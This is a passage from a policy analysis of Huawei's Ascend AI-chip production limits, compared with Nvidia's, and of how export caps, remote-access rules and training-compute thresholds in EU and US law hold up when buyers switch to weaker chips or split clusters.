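| Chinese-made HBM stacks | about 2 million | 8 | 250,000 |

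On this forecast, Huawei could finish only about 250,000 chips because about 95 per cent of the logic dies would have no memory. Doubling the supply of memory stacks would double the number of finished chips, even with no more dies.

### Wafers and yield

Huawei's main foundry is now SMIC, the largest in mainland China. SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits using very short-wavelength light. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the most critical layers two to four times to get finer detail than one exposure can produce.

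*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that this takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as at TSMC. It also estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. Assuming that the premium is per wafer and that yields are 20 per cent at SMIC and 60 per cent at TSMC, a working die from SMIC would cost 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. A subsidised company may be willing to pay that, so high costs limit output less strictly than a missing part does.

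Die size has a large effect on yield. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, then:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At that defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's two-die AI chips and allows for dies lost at the wafer's edge.

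| Chip | Area of each die (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Pairs of good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |

The 950 is about half as fast as an H100, and the 910C about three-quarters as fast. But on these assumptions, a wafer of dies for the 950 provides more than twice as much computing power as one for the 910C, because many more of the 950's dies work. Huawei may therefore have accepted a weaker chip to get more total computing power. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and it makes the 950 on a newer process, so the defect rates may differ.

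SMIC appears to have enough wafers. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for this year would need about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for packaging failures. Even at a 20 per cent yield, making those dies would take only about 7,800 wafers a month.

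The American Enterprise Institute is even more optimistic about Chinese capacity, estimating that the roughly 90 suitable DUV machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could alone support several million wafers a year. That calculation starts from machines running at full speed every hour of the year, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

Huawei describes a tighter supply. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said in September that China's advanced chipmaking capacity still couldn't meet demand. Huawei's AI chips compete for that capacity with its phones and with its rival Cambricon, which was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Either SMIC has fewer usable wafers than outsiders think, or other customers have already claimed most of them.

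### Memory

Most analysts consider HBM the tightest supply constraint. The United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between, according to Patel and colleagues. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

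Epoch AI estimated how much of the stockpile was left for 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one package in five fails. On those assumptions, Huawei's production through 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips for smuggled memory. It expects the stockpile to run out this year.

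After that, supply depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers took more. A smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much.

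This gives only about 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, and the estimate depends heavily on timing assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each wafer production rate only at the end of the year, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Huawei has also redesigned its chips around the shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has fast memory and suits training and text generation. The 950PR is meant mainly for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth, and its memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that the 950PR doesn't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option in 2025, calling slower memory unsuitable for leading language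 models and large-scale inference.

Epoch AI also calculated how much more computing power Nvidia could produce than Huawei if Huawei used only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

More memory will help Huawei a great deal, but by 2028 the company will lose much of that benefit because its chips are weaker. The gap in total memory bandwidth is smaller, falling from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028, so Huawei's output is more useful for text generation than for training.

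### Packaging and testing

A finished chip works only if the plant attaches every part correctly. If each of a 910C's ten main parts had a 98 per cent chance of being attached correctly, only 82 per cent of the packages would work. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent do. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight scarce HBM stacks, so plants try to find faulty parts before assembly.

Packaging is one of China's strengths, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. Huawei's next generations of chips will be harder to package. Epoch AI expects most of their promised gains to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both create more ways for packaging to fail.

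An Ascend chip also takes about eight months to make, from the start of the wafer to the finished package, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Similar chips at TSMC take about three months. The longer process delays any increase in output, though it doesn't reduce output once production is steady. A wafer that SMIC starts in December 2026 would yield finished Ascend chips around August 2027.

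### Estimates of Huawei's output

Analysts disagree even about past production. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, about double its 2025 output. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, used two scenarios, one based on the higher published estimates and a "very aggressive" one with twice as many chips.

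| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | – | Official statement |
| IEEE ComSoc, from Bloomberg | about 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 from Chinese HBM alone | Counts of dies and memory stacks |
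| McGuire, December 2025, median | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of published estimates |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Memory supply from each source |

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs, and 320,000 950DTs, of which 80,000 use smuggled memory. Together they are as fast as about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips this year, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

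Other evidence suggests that customers may receive fewer than 1.5 million chips this year. At two dies per chip, Huawei would need at least 3 million good dies to supply that many. Its reported plan for 2026 was for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips. Huawei may have raised its plans since, and the 950's smaller dies would make that easier.

The new chips are also arriving slowly. Huxiu reports that Eric Xu described 950PR volumes as still small this autumn and expected large shipments of 950DT supernodes only at the end of this year or early in 2027. Without the 950DTs, Epoch AI's total falls to the equivalent of about 720,000 H100s. If Huawei also delivers only half of the 950PRs, the total falls to about 530,000.

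Huawei's expected revenue is also low for 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast of $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or about 84 billion yuan. Sellers quoted 60,000 yuan for a 950PR at the start of the year, and at that price 750,000 of them would bring in 45 billion yuan. That would leave 39 billion yuan for the other 750,000 chips, an average of 52,000 yuan each, even though their memory is more expensive. Bulk discounts, or chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud, could explain some of the difference.

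Huawei's output is far below Nvidia's whichever estimate is right. Even in McGuire's aggressive scenario, in which Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, its output drops relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if China devoted 18 times as many wafers to HBM in 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 per cent as much that year as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

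### What customers have installed

Huawei's own deployment figures provide a partial check on the production estimates. TechNode reported 1,000 or more supernodes, which at 384 chips each contain at least 384,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of about 300,000 H100s. That is consistent with Patel and colleagues' estimate of 653,000 910C shipments in 2025 alone. Huawei also sells the chips in smaller servers, so the supernode count gives only a minimum for its output.

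This is a small amount of computing power by American standards. McGuire reported in December 2025 that the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. All of Huawei's supernodes together are only slightly faster than that one American site was a year ago. Nvidia makes that much computing power in about five days, at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

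Estimates of the total AI computing power installed in each country are rougher. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the United States had more than 70 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI's separate work on smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. At this year's rate, Nvidia produces about that much computing power in a month, though it sells to many countries besides the United States.

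Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. Xu said that Ascend production was still far from meeting domestic demand, and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200s. Shilov reported that Huawei has also put off selling its chips widely abroad.

A company has commercial reasons to say its product is selling out, so prices are better evidence. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that by September sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000. Reuters attributed the increases mainly to the rising cost of HBM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has no HBM, its higher price suggests that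 other parts are also scarce, or that buyers are willing to pay more.

At its September price of $35,000, the 950DT is also much worse value than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $35,000, the B300 offers nearly 6 times as much.

A shortage of Ascend chips means that a Chinese company can't order three times as many whenever it needs to make up for their lower speed. The shortage doesn't by itself prove that export limits work, because American companies also want more chips than Nvidia can make.

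### What a million H200s would add

In January 2026, McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, estimated that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power installed in China that year by 250 percent, compared with using only domestic chips. That month's rule change capped exports of each chip at half the number sold to American customers. The implied domestic supply is:

1,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 400,000 H200-equivalents

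Two other think tanks made similar estimates. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the rule's maximum of about 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent, which implies a domestic supply below 356,000. CNAS (2026) described almost 900,000 of the chips as more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year, which implies fewer than 450,000. These estimates may rely on some of the same forecasts, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

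Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone is more than twice as high, at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. A million H200s would add about 114 per cent to that supply, instead of 250 per cent. Foreign memory may account for part of the difference. Excluding the chips that Epoch AI thinks use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, Huawei's 2026 output falls to the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s.

By either figure, a single American licensing decision could give China more computing power than Huawei produces in a year. If China could produce as many weaker chips as it wanted, a million H200s would matter much less. The estimate is strong evidence that a limit on imported chips also limits China's total computing power, at least for now.

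The 250 per cent figure is what the new policy could allow, but actual imports have been far smaller. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China, which would add only 5 to 10 per cent to domestic supply. According to Huxiu, Nvidia disclosed in August that it hadn't sold all the H200s it had permission to sell. The US and Chinese governments both restrict the trade, so low sales don't show that Chinese companies have enough chips.

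### Were past forecasts too low?

Critics of the controls can point out that outsiders have repeatedly underestimated Chinese production. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was a quarter of what Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI later estimated. McGuire's "very aggressive" scenario for that year matched Epoch AI's later central estimate. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million. The American Enterprise Institute also concludes that Chinese production is growing far faster than American policymakers expected.

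Some of the confusion comes from how people count chips. McGuire cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the firm's September 2025 analysis gives 805,000 for 2025 and a figure close to McGuire's range for 2026. Mixing up dies and finished chips can also double or halve an estimate.

Much of Huawei's unexpected output came from stockpiled foreign parts, which it can use only once, so past surprises don't prove that Chinese factories will keep beating forecasts. The prediction about HBM has also held up fairly well. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will make about 750,000 chips with HBM this year, only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Its total chip output is higher than expected because it found a use for chips with slower memory.

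Chinese factories could still produce more than forecast. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own chip plants, and some reports suggest these plants could together produce more than SMIC. CXMT could also convert ordinary memory lines to HBM faster than analysts expect.

Even if Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is too low by the same factor as the Commerce Department's was for 2025, Huawei would make the equivalent of only 3.5 million H100s, about 15 per cent of Nvidia's output. To match Nvidia this year, Huawei would have to make about 26 times what Epoch AI estimates.

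But matching Nvidia is a very high standard. On Epoch AI's central estimate, Huawei's chips would provide enough computing power in 2025 for three data centres the size of Colossus, if Huawei's customers combined the chips. The production evidence supports the view that China can't match America's total computing power in the next few years, but it doesn't rule out a few very large training runs on Chinese chips, especially if Beijing directs scarce chips to one or two developers.

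Better production figures would narrow the disagreement. For logic, the most useful figures would be how many wafers SMIC and Huawei's own plants start for AI chips each month and how many good dies each wafer yields. For memory, analysts need to know how many of CXMT's HBM stacks pass testing. They also need counts of finished chips by model, since the 950PR and 950DT have the same peak speed but very different uses. Laboratories that take chips apart could check whether the dies and memory come from Chinese factories.

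The first half of 2027 should be a good test, because Huawei will probably have used up its foreign HBM by then. If CXMT's capacity grows steadily, Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Huawei could finish roughly 400,000 950DTs with Chinese memory in those six months. Output of a million chips would mean analysts had again underestimated Chinese factories, while output of 100,000 would mean the shortage is worse than Epoch AI thinks.

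## Are limits on training compute exposed in the same way?

Some AI laws set a training-compute threshold, which is based on the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of which chips perform them. The total is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic). Developers may legally cross a threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

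A developer can't get under a limit on training compute by switching to weaker chips, because it would need more of them to do the same arithmetic. Other things weaken the limit, and better algorithms probably weaken it most.

### Counting a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two methods. One starts from the hardware:

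training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The other starts from the model. For most large dense language models, it is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to correct the model's errors. The formula has no term for hardware.

The two methods give similar answers for DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so the calculation usually counts only the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token. Those parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's 2.788 million chip-hours, at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and 38.9 per cent utilisation, give 3.9 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

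Unlike TPP, this count gives every operation equal weight, whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Developers must also count the computation used to generate private training data. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests, failed experiments and calculations that chips repeat to save memory don't count. A developer whose chips are short of memory may therefore use more electricity on repeated calculations without raising the legal total.

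### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
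| Highest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

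The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A company can be fined just for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

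The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

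New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. Both states' laws face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself.

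The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds matters for real models. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which is above the European threshold and below both American ones. DeepSeek-V3 is below all three.

### The same run on two kinds of chip

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Its cluster has to perform 1.29 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.

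| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 989 | about 780 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Chips | about 32,500 | about 55,000 |
| Machines | about 4,060 eight-chip servers | about 143 CloudMatrix 384 systems |
| Power | about 41 megawatts | about 80 megawatts |
| Operations that count in law | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

The table assumes that both clusters run without interruption and do all their arithmetic at 16 bits. For each CloudMatrix system, it uses the rounded peak of 300 petaflops and a power draw of 559 kilowatts. The H100 power figure is based on Nvidia's maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server and leaves out the network between servers. Neither power figure includes cooling.

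The 30 per cent utilisation is the least certain assumption. Huawei's Pangu team reported it for about 6,000 older Ascend chips, and this cluster would have nine times as many. At 20 per cent, the developer would need about 82,000 chips and 120 megawatts, but the legal total would still be 10²⁶ operations.

China could physically make this substitution. The 55,000 chips are about a seventh of those in the supernodes that Huawei says it has installed. The extra electricity for the whole run would cost about $5 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chips would cost about $660 million at $12,000 each. A per-chip threshold would have made this run harder, but a training-compute threshold applies to it in the same way as to the H100 run.

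Some forms of substitution even raise the operation count. If a developer spreads a training run over several distant sites and loses 40 per cent of its value, it has to perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to match a 10²⁶-operation run, and all of them count towards the limit.

### Better algorithms

A fixed number of operations buys a better model each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate:

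compute needed = starting compute × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

| Time | Compute for the same performance (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Ascend 910Cs for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 55,000 |
| After one year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,500 | 19,400 |
| After two years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 6,900 |
| After three years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 2,400 |

After two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using fewer chips than the 8,192 Ascend cards China Telecom has already used for one model. That training run would fall far below the American thresholds, and within another few months a matching run would also fall below the European one, even if the developer had no intention of evading the law.

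Efficiency may not improve so steadily. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the earlier study implied for 2012 to 2023. Their small-scale experiments and a review of other research accounted for less than a hundredfold. They could explain about 6,900-fold only by including gains that grow with the size of the training run, and most of that came from a single change, the move from recurrent networks to the transformer design that today's language models use. Efficiency gains may therefore be much smaller for modest training runs than for large ones, and another change as important as the transformer may not come in time to sustain the earlier rate.

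Even at the slow end of the 2024 estimate, the compute needed falls by more than two-thirds in two years. Sastry and colleagues listed algorithmic progress among the main limits of regulating compute, along with dangerous specialised models that need little of it. The usual remedy is to revise the threshold. Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, which is why France and Germany wanted to raise it. But raising it would leave out more models as capable as those that first worried legislators. The Commission's power to designate individual models is a better answer than either the current threshold or a higher one, though it depends on officials noticing the model.

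### Distillation, later training and inference

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent". The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. Generating a trillion tokens of private training data with it takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold, even though the student may have picked up many of the parent's abilities.

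If the parent model's outputs are already public, even the compute used to generate them doesn't count. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The amended law uses California's definition, which has no such clause.

Developers have limited room to avoid a training threshold by spending compute after pretraining. The EU guidelines treat all later training by the same company as part of the same model, and the American definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But another company that trains the model further takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly the threshold itself, without taking on those duties.

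Inference doesn't count toward any of the three thresholds. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 74 billion operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ operations and a 100,000-token answer takes a hundred times as many. Many models answer hard questions better when they can work through them at length, and developers can also run many copies at once, but neither changes the legal total.

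This gap matters more for countries that rely on weaker chips, because those chips replace stronger ones most easily in inference. A Chinese developer could use its limited training capacity to train a model below the threshold, then run it on a large stock of Ascend chips to improve its results with more inference compute.

### Relying on the developer

All three thresholds rely largely on developers' own calculations of their training compute. Under the 30 per cent margin, a developer whose run took 10²⁵ FLOP could report 7.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith. Deliberate under-reporting is riskier now that the Commission can demand documents and inspect models.

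An outsider can roughly check a report of training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run, which gives the most computation the cluster could have done. This check is harder for Huawei's 910B because published figures for its peak speed differ by more than a third. Substitution can therefore make a false report harder to catch, even though it doesn't change the true amount of training compute.

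Jurisdiction is the more serious limit. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and offering a model for download can be enough. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee an exemption. But a Chinese developer that trains a model on Ascend chips and serves only customers in China doesn't have to report anything to Brussels, California or New York. Export controls can still affect that developer, because they withhold a product it needs. A training-compute threshold affects only developers that want access to the regulator's market or have something there that the regulator can fine.

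### The American cluster threshold

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that covered both models and clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, which covered some of the small but dangerous models that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

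The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that met three conditions:

- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Its theoretical peak was at least 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

Performing 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 51,000 at 8 bits, and Biden's executive order didn't say which precision to use. Probably no cluster was that large when he signed it. By late 2025, xAI's Colossus would have been more than five times the 8-bit figure.

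Weaker chips gave no advantage under the cluster test either, because it added up peak speeds. A cluster with lower utilisation therefore reached the threshold while doing less useful work. In the 10²⁶ example, the Ascend cluster's 16-bit peak is 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and the H100 cluster's is 3.2 × 10¹⁹. Both are below the threshold, even at 8 bits, so the developer would have had to report the model, which either cluster could train in 90 days, but not the cluster itself.

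Splitting the machines between data centres was an easier way to avoid coverage. Two data centres with 40,000 H100s each have a combined 8-bit peak of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, but each has only half of that, so neither was covered. Connecting them with fast fibre made no difference, because the definition applied to each data centre separately. The order also didn't specify whether neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as a single data centre.

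An owner could instead have used links of exactly 100 gigabits per second. Many AI clusters use 400-gigabit links, and cutting their speed to a quarter would lower the largest efficient H100 run from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 8 × 10²⁵ under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's scaling rule. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would lose some efficiency but remain possible. It was also unclear whether the limit applied to each link or to a machine's links combined, which would total 800 gigabits per second for a server with eight 100-gigabit cards.

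In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, but never finalised, a permanent version of the reporting rule. The proposal dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by using several sites. But it also raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links, which the original order covered, could have fallen outside the proposed rule.

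## Which measures would hold better

Replacing one fast chip with several slow ones takes more silicon, memory, cables and electricity. A limit holds up best against substitution when it applies to something the buyer needs more of after substituting. A per-chip threshold does not do this, because a buyer can add any number of weak chips without exceeding it.

Officials also have to be able to observe what they limit and enforce the limit on companies in other countries. It helps if the limit affects few harmless buyers. The US government kept raising the old MTOPS limits on supercomputers largely because they had begun to cover ordinary office servers.

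### Caps on total sales

An aggregate limit adds up the TPP of every chip a buyer receives, so the buyer can't gain arithmetic speed by ordering weaker ones.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied such limits to most of the world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. Each remaining country could have bought up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for companies that met American security requirements.

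A separate exception for small orders would have let a company buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allocation. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, buyers had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when they reached the yearly maximum, and the bureau wanted advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. Thirty companies buying the maximum would have received more in one year than their country's three-year allocation. The cap would therefore have depended on officials checking who owned the companies.

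The rule's biggest problem was that it restricted buyers in well over a hundred countries to keep chips from reaching a few others. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called it "poorly calibrated" and complained that the government had written it without formal consultation. The association also rejected the government's claim that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The Trump administration dropped the rule within four months.

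Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has capped chip sales to China. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must show that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to American customers. The Bureau measures both in aggregate TPP, from the day the chip went on sale in the United States to the day of the application. If Nvidia has shipped 1.8 million H200s to American customers, for example, it can apply to send up to 900,000 to China and Macau.

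The think tank CNAS estimated that the cap allows almost 900,000 H200s. That is about 14 billion TPP, or 18 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. It is also slightly more computing power than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

The design of the cap is better than its size. Each chip's allowance for China is half its American sales, which blocks workarounds like the H20, because a chip made only for China has no American sales and so gets no allowance. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. But each product has its own allowance, so AMD's MI325X adds to the total. The allowance also grows with American demand, regardless of how much computing power China already has.

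Officials can check the cap from the seller's shipping records, but they are much less able to check what happens after delivery. The buyer must keep military users out, screen anyone who rents the chips, and get permission before transferring models trained on them to undisclosed users. Smuggled chips don't appear in the seller's records of sales to China, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is larger than the H200 allowance.

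The cap isn't limiting sales for now. If Grunewald is right that about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China, buyers have used less than 5 per cent of the allowance.

### The remote-access rule

A cap on shipments to China doesn't cover the chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This meant a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia even when shipping them to the company was illegal.

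A new rule ended this for large rentals on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

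The limit is small:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 = about 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ (72 × 40,000 TPP per Blackwell chip) = about four NVL72 racks

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly 70 per cent of the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. They could complete a training run of that size in a little over four months, but one the size of GPT-5's would take seven years. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, had imported nearly 180 times the limit, if its chips averaged the speed of an H100.

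#### What counts towards the 12 million

The limit covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This is an improvement on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which counted each data centre separately. The limit also sets no threshold for link speed, so engineers can't avoid it by keeping connections just below one.

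The drawback is that nobody can tell from outside whether two sites are working together. A Chinese company could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators. For inference, that would work almost as well as one large site. To train one model across all ten, the company would have to exchange results between them, which should count as linking them. But methods such as DiLoCo need so little traffic between sites that the operators might not notice.

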